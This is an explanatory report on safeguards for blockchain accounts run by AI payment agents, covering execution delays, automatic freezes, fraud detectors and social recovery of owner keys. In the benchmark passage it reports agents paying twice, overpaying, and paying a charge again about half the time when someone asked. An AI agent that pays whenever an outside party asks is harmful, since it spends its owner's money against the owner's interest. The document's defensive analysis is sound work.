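The fastest response came from software. The Rainbow Bridge moves assets between Ethereum and another blockchain, NEAR. Anyone can submit a record of a NEAR block to the bridge's Ethereum contract, with a deposit, and anyone who sees that it is false can challenge it. On Saturday, 20 August 2022, an attacker submitted a fabricated block that could have released the bridge's money. Automated watchdogs challenged it 31 seconds later, according to CryptoSlate's timestamps, and the attacker lost the 5 ETH deposit. Alex Shevchenko, head of the company behind the bridge, wrote in the thread *on the Rainbow Bridge attack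 during the weekend* (2022) that the attacker had hoped the security team would be away. The team checked the bridge within an hour.

The watchdogs could be that fast because they had a definitive record to check against, the NEAR blockchain. No such record shows whether an agent's $3,000 payment to a new supplier is right. Software can check the payment against a list of approved invoices, but a person has to judge anything not on the list.

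People took much longer when they had to find the problem themselves. On 7 July 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would have handed over the $3.1 million treasury of Yam Finance, a small lending and investment project. The attacker submitted it indirectly, which made it hard to see. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the team noticed the proposal two days later, after it had reached a quorum, and stopped it. A one-day delay would have ended before the team noticed the attack.

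A delay also gives people time to catch honest mistakes. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* describes how the security firm found an error during a routine review of a proposal at Compound, a lending service. The firm told the sponsor, who cancelled the proposal, saving $120,000 in Compound's token. Few owners of an agent account will have reviewers whose job is to read every proposal, as Compound did.

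On the XRP Ledger, the blockchain associated with the payments company Ripple, approval has to last for the whole wait. Software changes take effect only if more than 80% of validators support them for two weeks without a break. CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Delays Lending Protocol Activation After Formal Verification Finds Issues* reports that three lending changes lost that support on 1 December 2026, eight to ten days before they were due to start, after mathematical checks of the code found problems. One ended up with 28 of the 29 votes it needed. Wise (2026), in *XRPL operators abort on-chain lending at the eleventh hour*, says the delay now runs into 2027. Under this rule, a signer who has second thoughts can withdraw, whereas Ben, in the Safe example, can't take back a signature on his own. This approach would suit changes to an agent account's rules, where a two-week wait usually does little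 harm.

Other organisations had a delay but no quick way to cancel. ENS, which registers readable names for Ethereum addresses, holds approved proposals for two days. According to its documentation, cancelling one had to go through the same process as a malicious proposal, so ENS put 3.8 million votes in a contract that could only vote against proposals. In November 2026 a proposal to transfer control of contracts at Unlock, a membership platform, passed with 60.8% of the votes. Coin Insider's *Unlock Warns Base Users to Revoke Approvals Over Proposal* reports that it could run from 1 December and that the company behind the platform couldn't override the vote. The company could only tell users to revoke their payment approvals by 30 November. The delay protected people who read the warning in time and could withdraw their own money, but it didn't protect the treasury.

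### What can't wait

Delaying every payment is simple to set up and stops a thief from moving money out quickly, but it is unworkable for many agents. An agent that buys data by the request has to pay before it gets an answer, so a delay would hold up every request. A trade agreed at today's price may be a bad one by tomorrow.

Delays are most dangerous when the account has debts. Suppose an agent account has borrowed $7,500 against $10,000 of ether, and the lender sells the ether if the loan reaches 80% of the ether's value. The loan reaches that limit if the ether falls 6.25%, to $9,375, which can happen in an afternoon. If the agent's repayment has to wait 12 hours, the lender may sell first.

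The alternative is to delay only the transactions that could do serious harm. *Self-locked assets for individuals*, a thread on Safe's forum, describes a way to do this. An investor worried about kidnappers wanted a seven-day delay on every withdrawal but none on trades. Another member suggested a Safe with no usable owner key and two roles. A trader role can act immediately, but only on approved contracts, while an admin role can do anything but has to go through the Delay Modifier. The owner of an agent account could give the agent key the trader role and keep the admin role. The approved list needs to cover tokens as well as exchanges, because otherwise a thief with the agent key could create a worthless token, as Drift's attacker did, and have the account buy it with all its money.

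For an agent that pays bills and occasionally borrows, the rules might look like this:

| Transaction | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases within a small daily total | None | The cap already limits the loss |
| Repaying the account's own loan to an approved lender | None | A thief gains nothing from it |
| A large payment, or any payment to a new recipient | 12 hours | Long enough for a sleeping owner |
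| Withdrawing a loan's collateral | 12 hours | It frees money for a thief to take |
| Raising a cap, or adding a recipient, key, module or owner | Three days | It can switch off every other rule |
| Lowering a cap, revoking a key or freezing the account | None | It can only reduce what a thief can do |

In the earlier example of 50 payments a day, 48 of them under $5, a universal delay would hold up all 50. These rules would hold up at most the two invoices, and a supplier who gives 30 days to pay won't notice a 12-hour delay. However, the rules make the account more complicated, with more settings to get wrong.

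As with confirmation requests, the size limit that triggers a delay has to apply to the day's total, not to each payment. CodeHawks' *Timelock Delay Can Be Bypassed via Transaction Splitting* (2025) describes a contract that made larger payments wait longer and let anything under 1 ETH through at once. Signers could empty an account holding more than 100 ETH without any delay by sending many payments under 1 ETH.

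A delay can also replace a missing approval. *An easy to use timelock for the Safe Wallet*, another thread on the forum, discusses a guard that lets a transaction go ahead immediately if a verifier has signed it, or after a wait if not. An agent account could treat the owner's confirmation on a hardware wallet as that signature. An urgent invoice would be paid as soon as the owner confirmed it, and an unconfirmed one would be paid the next day unless somebody cancelled it. This keeps bills paid while the owner is on holiday, but it reverses the safer rule that unanswered requests lapse, so it makes sense only for recipients the account has paid before.

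### Gnosis Pay's three minutes

Gnosis Pay, which connects a Visa card to a Safe account, delays every transaction except card payments, which go through a module with a daily limit, one permitted token and one permitted recipient. Other transactions, such as a transfer to a friend, wait in the Delay Modifier's queue. When a user joins, Gnosis Pay replaces the Safe's owner with an address that nobody can use, so the user can't sign a transaction that skips the queue.

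Gnosis Pay gives the delay as three minutes. This is consistent with Gnosisscan's log for one delay contract on the same blockchain, where five transactions between October 2025 and January 2026 each ran 185 seconds after entering the queue.

The delay is short because its main purpose is to protect card payments. When a customer pays in a shop, Visa approves the purchase before the money leaves the Safe, so without a delay the customer could empty the account in between. Gnosis Pay says that three minutes gives it time to settle the purchase first. Even this short delay stops the card from working while another transaction is waiting and prevents the account from doing swaps.

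Gnosis Pay also tells customers that the delay gives them a small window to block a suspicious transaction, but a person may well miss it. The first step in *Clear Gnosis Pay delay queue*, a help page from the wallet company Zeal, is to copy the account's address into a web link by hand, and someone who had never done this could easily spend three minutes on it. Software that checked each queued payment and cancelled the bad ones could act in time.

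On 1 June 2026, thieves stole $1.5 million from Gnosis Pay accounts by exploiting a flaw in how Zodiac modules checked signatures. Basis Desk's *Gnosis Pay Discloses $1.8M Exploit on Zodiac Modules* (2026), an AI-written news report, adds that another $300,000 was left stranded, that the attack affected 5,281 wallets before the company paused its services, and that Gnosis covered the users' losses. The thieves either bypassed the three-minute delay queue or waited it out without being stopped. An agent account could copy Gnosis Pay's structure but delay transfers by hours.

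### Two traps in the guard

Optimism's guard checks transactions that the owners sign. Its specification warns that payments made through a module skip the guard, so every module has to be safe without it. On an agent account, that module is usually the agent's own allowance. Payments from the allowance should go through immediately, but a bug in its code, or a second module that somebody installed and forgot, could let the whole balance out without any delay.

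Revoking that allowance, however, takes an owner-signed transaction, which the guard does delay. If the delay is three days and the agent's allowance is $500 a day with fixed resets, a thief with the agent's key can take up to $2,000 after the owners have signed the revocation. The owners therefore need a way to stop the agent without going through the queue. Optimism has a module that can do almost nothing except trigger emergency pauses, and an agent account could have one that can only cancel the agent's permission.

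Adding a Zodiac delay to the modules' payments closes part of the gap, but the guard's delay can hold up a cancellation. If the Safe owns the Zodiac queue, the owners have to sign a transaction to skip a payment, and that transaction has to wait for the guard. The Zodiac cooldown then has to be longer than the guard's delay plus the time the owners take to notice the payment and decide whether to skip it.

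The other trap is removing the guard. Cancelling a transaction marks it as cancelled in the guard's records, but the Safe has no record of the cancellation, so the signatures stay valid. Suppose the Safe's next sequence number is 41 and the owners have cancelled a malicious transfer numbered 42. If they remove the guard using number 41, the Safe's next number becomes 42, and anyone with the old signatures can submit the transfer and have it run immediately. Clearing the guard's settings and reinstalling it is only slightly better, because this erases the cancellation and the guard will schedule the transfer a second time.

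The remedy is again an empty transaction with the cancelled one's sequence number. Optimism recommends in its code running one after every cancellation. While the guard is in place, the empty transaction must also wait out the delay, so it is best to schedule it right after the cancellation, well before anyone considers removing the guard.

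## Automatic freezes on abnormal activity

A pending payment is safe only if somebody checks it in time. An automatic freeze has software do the checking, at any hour and with the ability to react in seconds. It has four parts: a signal that the software measures, a rule for when that signal triggers a freeze, the power to stop payments, and a way to release the account afterwards.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a day for data and computing. Its owner runs a monitor that counts the payments (the signal) and freezes the agent if it makes more than 500 in an hour (the rule). The monitor does this through the wallet provider, which then refuses the agent's requests (the power), and the owner lifts the freeze from a phone after reading the recent payments (the release). One missing part can make the others useless. Chainflip's monitor gave a warning eight minutes after the first theft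 but had no power to stop anything.

A monitor that reads the blockchain detects a payment only after the money has gone, so it can stop only later payments. Placing the monitor between the agent and the signing key lets it stop the first payment too, but a thief who has copied the whole key can bypass it.

### Signals

| Signal | What the software checks | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Whether a payment is far above what this agent usually spends | A thief can send many small payments |
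| Speed | Payments per minute or per hour | Honest agents also work in bursts |
| New recipient | Whether the account has paid this address before | Some agents buy from new sellers all day |
| Unusual contract | Whether the agent is calling a program or function for the first time | Every new task looks unusual |
| Simulated outcome | What the balances and the account's rules would be after the transaction | Conditions can change before the real transaction runs |
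| Loss of solvency | Whether the account holds what its records say it should | The money has already gone |

To simulate a transaction, the software runs it on a copy of the blockchain's current state and checks the result. At Bybit, this would have shown that the supposedly routine transfer replaced the program controlling the account.

Agents' most common mistakes may not trigger a freeze that looks for large payments, rapid payments or new addresses. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 175 of 960 payment runs failed. Paying twice for the same thing accounted for 55 of the failures, and paying more than the listed price accounted for another 55. When someone asked an agent to pay a charge again, it did so 48% of the time.

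Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured how well detectors catch fraud in agent payments. They generated payment sessions from real price and settlement data, added twenty kinds of fraud, and set the detectors' thresholds using only honest traffic. The detectors flagged 6.5% of the honest test sessions, so when they flagged a kind of fraud at about the same rate, they could not distinguish it from honest activity.

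| What went wrong | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent paid twice, with no attacker involved | 99.8% |
| A payment exceeded the agent's limit | 90% |
| Payments crept upwards | 89% |
| The agent split a large sum to stay under a limit | 53% |
| Payments came too fast | 11% |
| Someone substituted another payee | 6% |
| A genuine seller overcharged by 15% to 70% | 3% |
| Payments rotated among different payees | 0% |

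Most rows are based on about 30 sessions, so the mid-range figures could be off by nearly 20 percentage points. Both researchers work at Gordon AI and built the detectors, which makes the many poor scores easier to believe.

Double payments are easy to catch if the software gives each intended purchase its own identifier, because both payments then carry the same one. Overcharging is hard to catch because honest prices also vary. About 15% of honest purchases in the data cost at least 1.15 times the quoted price, and a stricter price rule would have refused roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. The score for substituted payees is low, but an owner whose agent has a dozen suppliers doesn't need a detector for that, because a recipient list catches every substitution.

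### Fixed rules and learned detectors

A fixed rule is a preset threshold, such as 500 payments an hour. A learned detector is a statistical model that scores each payment by comparing it with past ones. Fixed rules are predictable, a contract can enforce them, and the owner can see at once why the account froze, but a simple rule checks only one event at a time.

*An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) tested a set of rules on simulated bank data. The rules had an F1 score of 0.562 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of fraud caught. The rules scored zero on fraud that redirects payments meant for a genuine supplier, and on layering, which passes money through a chain of accounts to hide its origin. Each step in these schemes looks legitimate on its own.

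*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) combined a learned detector with fixed checks on the agent's identity, spending limit and permitted tasks. Adding the customer's past behaviour to the detector raised its F1 score from 0.52 to 0.67, and adding information about the agent raised it only to 0.69. The full system caught every payment outside the agent's permitted tasks, which a fixed check can do with certainty. It caught only 72% of payments by legitimate agents that had been taken over, the case where an owner most needs help. Overall, it approved about 35% of fraudulent payments, and it rejected 1% of legitimate ones or sent them for review. The agents and attacks were simulated, so error rates on live payments could be quite different.

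A patient attacker can also manipulate a learned detector. Srivastava and Paul warn that a counterparty can gradually shift the history that the detector compares against. A seller who raises its price by 2% a week never makes an unusual charge, yet charges nearly three times as much after a year. A fixed price ceiling would eventually stop this, so it makes sense to keep fixed caps as a backstop to any learned detector.

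### Why agents are hard to profile

Card fraud systems benefit from cardholders' regular habits, since most people sleep at night, live in one place and mostly use the same shops. For an agent, a payment at 3 a.m. is as normal as one at noon. It may do nothing for six hours and then make 300 payments in five minutes because a job has arrived.

An agent's normal activity can also change overnight. If its owner switches it from buying weather data to booking freight, it will legitimately pay new recipients, in larger amounts and at different intervals. Replacing the model behind the agent can have a similar effect even if the task stays the same, for example if the new model retries failed purchases more often. Automated trading has the same problem. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, says firms should consider testing again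 after changes such as retraining a model or altering thresholds or kill-switch logic. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

New agents have no history, but a detector can't block them for that reason, since new customers don't have one either. Learning from other people's agents doesn't help much yet. The live traffic that Srivastava and Paul examined included only six agents, and one of them made 81.6% of the payments.

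After the agent's task or model changes, the owner should probably discard the old activity profile, set a tight spending cap, and let the monitor record activity for about a week before it can freeze anything.

### Two false freezes a day

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when bad payments are rare. Suppose that one payment in 100,000 is bad, and that the detector catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. With 2,000 payments a day, the account has

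- 0.02 bad payments a day, or one every 50 days, of which the detector catches 0.019;
- 1,999.98 good payments a day, of which it flags about 2.

The share of freezes that are justified is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.019 / (0.019 + 2.0) ≈ 0.9%

where *p* is the share of payments that are bad, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate. Over 50 days the owner deals with about 100 false freezes and one real one. If each takes an hour to lift, the agent is idle for two hours a day.

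Catching every bad payment would raise the share of justified freezes only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the freezes to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Measured rates are much higher, and at Ogunsusi's 1%, the same account would have about 20 false alarms a day. Running several detectors together adds more false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest traffic, together flagged 47% of it.

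Checking alarms also costs money. The median payment in their data was $0.007, and they put the cost of one human review at 143 times that, or about $1. If only 0.94% of alarms are real, a $1 review is worth its cost only if catching a real theft would save more than about $106. A tiny payment isn't worth reviewing for its own sake, but an alarm may be the first sign of a theft that would use up the whole daily cap.

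It is better to run the detector only on the kinds of payments that are most often bad. If 40 of the 2,000 daily payments go to new recipients, and these include every bad payment, then one in 2,000 payments to new recipients is bad. With the same error rates, the detector gives a false alarm about once every 25 days, and 32% of its alarms are real. Requiring two signals to agree also reduces false alarms, but by less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because a new task can cause both a burst of payments and a set of new recipients.

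### Making a false alarm cheaper

The software doesn't have to stop everything when it suspects one payment.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the suspicious payment | One late payment | Make payments that don't trigger the rule |
| Cut the daily limit from $500 to $50 | Larger purchases wait | Take $50 a day |
| Block new recipients | New suppliers wait | Pay addresses the account has already paid |
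| Freeze the agent key | All the agent's payments stop | Nothing with that key |
| Freeze the whole account | The owner can't pay anyone either | Nothing, if the account's contract enforces the freeze |

For the account above, an hour's freeze blocks about 83 payments, so two false freezes a day block about 167. If the software holds only the payment that raised each alarm, two false alarms a day delay two payments. Blocking new recipients is often the best second step, because a thief rarely gains by paying the owner's regular suppliers. This protects the account less if the approved recipients include an exchange, because a thief can create a worthless token and use the account to buy it there.

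Trading firms already use graded responses. Under ESMA's guidance, a soft block warns a trader who is near a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block can't be overridden by the trader. Repeated soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading. ESMA also expects firms to limit the running total as well as each order.

An agent account could follow the same pattern by holding a payment at the first alarm, blocking new recipients if a second follows within an hour, and freezing the agent key if the agent tries to exceed a hard limit. Owners should also count how often each rule fires and how often it was right, as ESMA asks firms to count their own triggers. After a few months, they would have a false-alarm rate for their own agent, which is more useful than a published one.

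### THORChain's halt

THORChain has one of the more developed automatic freezes, and a theft tested it on 15 May 2026. Every validator compares the balances the network should hold on each blockchain with the actual balances. Validators report any shortfall of more than 1%, and trading on a blockchain stops if more than 66% of them report it. The threshold isn't lower because rounding and timing can cause differences of up to 1%. Validators also simulate each outgoing payment before signing and refuse any that would leave a vault short.

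An attacker who had reconstructed the key to one THORChain vault took about $10.7 million. According to THORChain's first report, the network's solvency check triggered within minutes and halted signing and trading on six blockchains within about 52 minutes, without human help. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), a security company's review, cites the halt as a form of protection and adds that the network's own funds covered the loss, so no individual user lost money.

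THORChain's second report concedes that the automatic defences didn't stop the attack, because the money had left before any halt could take effect. A faster halt might not have helped, because it would have stopped the validators from signing together, and the attacker had the whole key and didn't need them. The halt also doesn't explain why the other four vaults survived. The report attributes that to the cost of repeating the attack, which would have required another validator with a deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The halt did stop people from trading with a network that had less money than its records showed, and a later vote by validators stopped the attacker's machine from leaving.

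The attacker's validator had made 864 signing attempts fail over two and a half days, about one every four minutes, to collect fragments of the key. These failures were a useful warning sign, but each one looked routine and earned a small penalty, and nobody was counting failures per validator. THORChain is now adding that count. The owner of an agent account can likewise track refused and failed payments, since a thief testing the limits of a stolen key will probably cause many of them before a large payment succeeds.

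### Knight Capital and trading kill switches

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital had limits and warnings, but they were not connected to its trading system. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Customers' orders set off obsolete code on that server, which kept sending orders to the market without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

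Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't linked to the software sending the orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. At the average rate those positions grew, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in about a second.

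Staff at Knight looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

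UK and EU rules now require a kill switch. Under the UK version, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately and know which algorithm sent each one. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of one button, as long as a single decision can withdraw any or all of the orders.

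An owner who runs ten agents could have one command that freezes all ten and another that freezes only the one misbehaving. The second command requires each agent to have its own key. If all ten share a key, the owner can't tell which agent made a payment or freeze that agent alone.

### Payments a UK bank may hold

UK banks can hold a single suspicious transfer while they investigate. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must establish them by the end of the next business day after it receives the order. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt. In a week without bank holidays, an order received on Monday morning can wait until Friday if the bank has grounds by Tuesday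 evening. *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a summary by the law firm CMS updated in March 2026, describes this as up to 72 extra hours.

By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the hold, the reason for it and any information it needs, unless it also suspects the customer or the law forbids telling them. It must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied, even if the four days have not run out. The bank must cover any interest or late-payment charges the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A bank that holds too many payments therefore bears some of the cost, whereas a wallet provider that halts all its users owes nothing for missed trades.

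The FCA says that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious and is at first only a reason to look further. Many customers have erratic accounts for good reasons, and so do agents.

The rule covers sterling transfers within the UK but not card payments that the seller initiates. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out, so a company that gives an agent access to its bank account should check whether it has opted out. Because the rule applies only to suspected fraud by someone else, it could cover an agent that a fraudster has manipulated, but not one that pays the wrong amount by mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did.

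### Who can cause a freeze, and who can lift it

Anyone who can produce the signal that triggers a freeze can freeze the account. If a shopping agent's account freezes after 500 payments in an hour, a competitor might be able to freeze it by sending the agent enough small jobs. Signals that outsiders can easily influence, such as tokens arriving from strangers, shouldn't trigger a freeze on their own. A thief might also set off false alarms until the owner turns the monitor off, and then steal from the account.

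THORChain requires more validators for longer freezes. One validator can pause trading for about an hour, once every three days or so. Each further validator can add an hour, or remove one by calling for trading to resume. On 15 May, 18 to 20 validators combined their pauses. A formal halt takes three votes, overturning it takes four, and reinstating it takes five. According to THORChain, waiting for a supermajority would be too slow during a theft, while letting one validator halt the whole network would invite abuse.

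Freezes on agent accounts need an expiry for the same reason, but an expiry also helps a thief who is willing to wait. A one-hour freeze that starts at 11.15 p.m. ends long before the owner wakes up. It seems better to let a freeze triggered by a weak signal last about 12 hours and then reopen the account with a low limit instead of the full one. If the agent has tried to exceed a hard limit, the freeze should stay until a person lifts it, as the trading rules require.

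A freeze can also cause losses if the account has open positions. Knight's loss came from the stocks it was left holding, so stopping the orders didn't end the loss. The UK trading rules require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and to have another way to manage its positions. An agent account therefore needs to exempt loan repayments from the freeze, as it does from a delay, and to have an owner key that can close positions while the agent is frozen.

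The agent must not be able to lift its own freeze, since an attacker who controls it would then lift the freeze too. The owner should lift it, taking the same precautions as when approving a payment. In a company, the person who runs the agent is a poor choice to lift the freeze, because they usually want the agent working again. In exceptional cases, UK trading firms can still submit a blocked order after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it, but the exception covers only that specific trade. Similarly, an owner can approve one urgent payment and leave the freeze in place.

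## Social recovery of a lost or stolen owner key

Restoring a frozen account requires the owner key. If the owner has lost that key, the account may stay frozen permanently, or the agent may keep spending within limits that nobody can change. Social recovery lets guardians, which are people, devices or services the owner chose in advance, install a new owner key. A guardian can't spend the account's money, but enough guardians acting together can decide who owns the account.

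Guardians matter when an account has a single owner key, or when the owners have lost too many keys to form a quorum. If a company loses one key of a 2-of-3 Safe account, the other two owners can replace it without guardians. Guardians can only replace the key of a smart contract account, because a plain account's address comes from its key.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued for this design in a 2021 essay. One key signs everyday transactions, and a majority of the guardians can replace it. The essay popularised the idea, but the wallet company Argent already had guardians in 2020.

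### A recovery from start to finish

Suppose Priya has a Safe account with one owner key, and an agent that pays her bills with its own limited key. She uses a recovery module made by the wallet developer Candide. Candide's *Account Recovery* sets out the procedure, which for her would go like this:

1. While she still has the owner key, Priya turns on the module and registers three guardians: her brother's wallet, a spare hardware wallet in her solicitor's safe, and a recovery service. She requires two of them to approve a recovery.
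2. She loses the device with the owner key, along with its recovery phrase. She creates a new key on a new device and reads its address to her brother over the phone.
3. Her brother signs a message that names the account, the blockchain, the new owner key and a sequence number for the recovery. Priya fetches the spare hardware wallet and signs the same message with it.
4. Somebody submits the two signatures. The module checks that they come from current guardians and starts the recovery delay, which is three days by default.
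5. After three days, anyone can complete the recovery. The module replaces the old owner key with the new one, while the address and the balance stay the same.

The signatures are valid on only one blockchain. If Priya uses the same address on Base and Ethereum, she needs the module on both, and her guardians have to approve a recovery on each.

Guardians can also replace several owners at once and set a new quorum, so an attacker who would otherwise have to steal three of five owner keys may find it easier to deceive two of three guardians. A guard that delays the owners' transactions doesn't delay a recovery, because the recovery goes through a module. The module's own delay is the only protection during a hostile recovery.

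### Two draft standards and a module in use

Each wallet maker builds recovery its own way. Two proposed Ethereum standards would give them a common interface, but both are still drafts.

*ERC-7093* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2023) separates the check on each guardian's approval from the rule about how many approvals are enough. A guardian can be anything whose approval a contract can check, including a passkey or a signed email, so a friend without a blockchain account can take part. The owner gives each guardian a weight and sets a delay for each threshold of combined weight. In the draft's example, three guardians weigh 30, 30 and 40. Any two of them reach the threshold of 50, which changes the owner after 24 hours, and all three reach the threshold of 100, which changes it immediately.

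The immediate route looks like a mistake for an account that holds a lot of money, because if all three guardians are deceived, the owner has no time to object. The draft's security section contains only "Needs discussion", and the draft has no reference implementation.

*ERC-7947* (Chystiakov, 2025) uses a single function for recovery. The owner registers recovery providers, which are contracts that check some kind of proof. Anyone with a proof that one provider accepts can name a new owner, and the account has to make the change at once. The interface has no delay and no way to cancel, although a provider could add its own delay. Since one provider is enough, every provider the owner adds gives an attacker another way in. If three providers each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%. Chystiakov also warns that a phisher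 could trick an owner into adding a provider that accepts fake proofs.

| | ERC-7093 | ERC-7947 | Candide's module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft since May 2023 | Draft since May 2025 | In use |
| Who approves | Guardians whose weights reach a total | Any one registered provider | A set number of guardians |
| Delay | The owner sets one for each total | None in the interface | 3 days by default, or 7 or 14 |
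| Who can cancel | The account, or the guardians | Nobody | The account |

The recovery delay in Candide's module can differ between accounts, so it needs checking for each one. Capezza (2024), in *Introducing Candide's Social Recovery Module*, announced that Safe had adopted the module with a default delay of 14 days, while Candide's *Social Recovery Module SDK Reference* now gives a default of three days. Both figures can be correct, because each deployed copy of the contract has one fixed delay, and an owner who wants a different delay enables a different copy.

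In version 0.1.0, removing a guardian had no effect on a recovery already under way. An owner who removed two hostile guardians could still lose the account at the end of the delay, unless they also cancelled the recovery. In version 0.2.0, which corrects problems that the security firm Certora found, any change to the guardians cancels any recovery under way. But accounts that enabled the old version still use it, and if a wallet app looks for their guardians in the new version, it finds none and the recovery fails.

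### Who can cancel a recovery

Somebody must be able to cancel a bad recovery during the delay. But the contract checks only signatures, which don't show whether Priya's guardians are helping her or robbing her, or whether the person cancelling with the owner key is Priya or a thief.

In Candide's module, only the owner key can cancel a recovery. This works well when the key is lost, since nobody can use it to cancel, and it lets an owner who still has the key stop hostile guardians. But a thief with a copy of the key can cancel every legitimate recovery. Candide accepts this risk because it assumes the chance of someone else controlling the key is close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for a key that has never left a hardware wallet, but much weaker for one stored on a laptop where an agent reads messages from strangers.

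Suppose Priya's account has three guardians, any two of whom can replace a lost or stolen owner key. If the owner key can't cancel a recovery, a thief who has it can't block the guardians from restoring Priya's access. However, two guardians can also work together to take the account, and Priya can't use her key to stop them even if she notices.

On an ordinary single-owner Safe, a thief with the owner key can send away the whole balance, remove the guardians or switch off the recovery module within seconds. Social recovery therefore helps after a theft only if something holds the thief back in the meantime, such as an execution delay on the owner's transactions. Changes to the guardians need a longer delay than the recovery. If a recovery takes three days and removing a guardian takes five, the guardians have two days to notice the theft and approve a new key.

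Wallet designers have tried three approaches: freezing the account during a recovery, requiring both the owner and a guardian to approve a cancellation, and choosing the new owner key in advance.

### Freezing the account during a recovery

Argent's early wallets locked when a recovery began and stayed locked for its 36-hour delay, so a thief with the owner key couldn't spend while the guardians replaced it. But anyone who could start a recovery could also stop an honest owner from spending.

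OpenZeppelin (2020) found that a stranger could take over an Argent wallet that had no guardians. Argent's contract required approvals from half the guardians, rounded up, which came to zero for such a wallet. The stranger could start a recovery without any signature and own the wallet 36 hours later. If the owner cancelled in time, the attacker could start again immediately. While the wallet was locked, the owner couldn't move money, close loan positions or add the guardian that would have ended the attack.

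OpenZeppelin counted 329 wallets at immediate risk, 74 of which held ether or tokens. Another 5,513 would have become vulnerable at their next upgrade, though Argent said most of them were inactive. Three days after the report, the owners of only 13 of the 329 wallets had added a guardian, even though Argent was contacting users. Argent replaced the contract a week after the report.

The zero was an ordinary bug, but fixing it would not prevent repeated locks, because a hostile group of guardians large enough to start one recovery could keep starting more. The account could stop this by refusing new recoveries for a few days after a cancellation, but that would help a thief who can cancel recoveries. A refusal period therefore suits only accounts where the owner key can't cancel alone. The lock should also allow loan repayments, as an automatic freeze should.

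### Cancelling together

Argent requires half the guardians, rounded up, to start a recovery. To cancel one takes a majority of the group made up of the owner and the guardians. With *n* guardians, the two numbers are

start = ⌈*n*/2⌉, cancel = ⌈(*n* + 1)/2⌉

With three guardians, any two can start a recovery. Either the owner and one guardian or two guardians without the owner can cancel it. A thief who has only the owner key therefore can't block a recovery. Two hostile guardians can't take the account as long as the owner can reach the third guardian during the delay.

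| Who can cancel, with three guardians | The owner key is lost | A thief has the owner key | Two guardians are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner key alone | Recovery works | The thief can block it | The owner can stop them |
| Two guardians | Recovery works | Recovery works | They take the account |
| The owner key and one guardian, or two guardians | Recovery works | Recovery works unless a guardian helps the thief | The owner can stop them with the third guardian's help |

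The rule works less well with one, two or four guardians than with three. With one, the owner key alone can cancel a recovery, and Argent warns that a thief who has the key could do this. With two, a single guardian can start a recovery, and the owner needs the other guardian to cancel it. An owner who still holds the key can therefore lose the account if one guardian turns hostile and the other can't be reached. With four, two guardians can still start a recovery, an attacker has more people to try to deceive, and the owner needs two guardians to cancel instead of one.

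An audit by ConsenSys Diligence (2023) describes a different arrangement that Argent tried on Starknet, another blockchain. The owner and the guardian must both sign most transactions, but either can start a process to replace the other on its own. If both do so, the owner takes precedence. A thief with the owner key therefore can't spend straight away, but can override the guardian's attempt to replace that key. Like Candide's design, this favors the owner key in a dispute, but it restricts spending more while the dispute lasts.

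### A successor key fixed in advance

In the designs above, guardians choose the new owner key. In *Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a 2022 proposal on an Ethereum research forum, the owner instead creates a second key in advance and records its address in the account. The guardians can transfer the account only to that address. Hostile guardians would therefore also have to steal the second key to take over the account, and someone who steals that key can't use it unless the guardians cooperate.

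Naming a successor key in advance protects against misuse by guardians better than any cancellation rule does. It protects against thieves only if changing the successor requires a waiting period, because the owner key can normally replace the successor, and a thief with that key would name their own. The successor key also has to be stored separately from the owner key. If both recovery phrases are in the same drawer, one burglary or fire can take both.

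An owner who loses both keys cannot recover the account. As an exception, the proposal suggests letting guardians choose any new owner after, say, 180 days without activity, but it notes that this gives guardians a reason to keep the owner from using the account. If an agent's payments count as activity, the 180 days may never pass, so only use of the owner key should restart the count. A reply on the forum suggests a chain of successors instead, with a full recovery and a delay at each link, so that losing one key doesn't end the chain.

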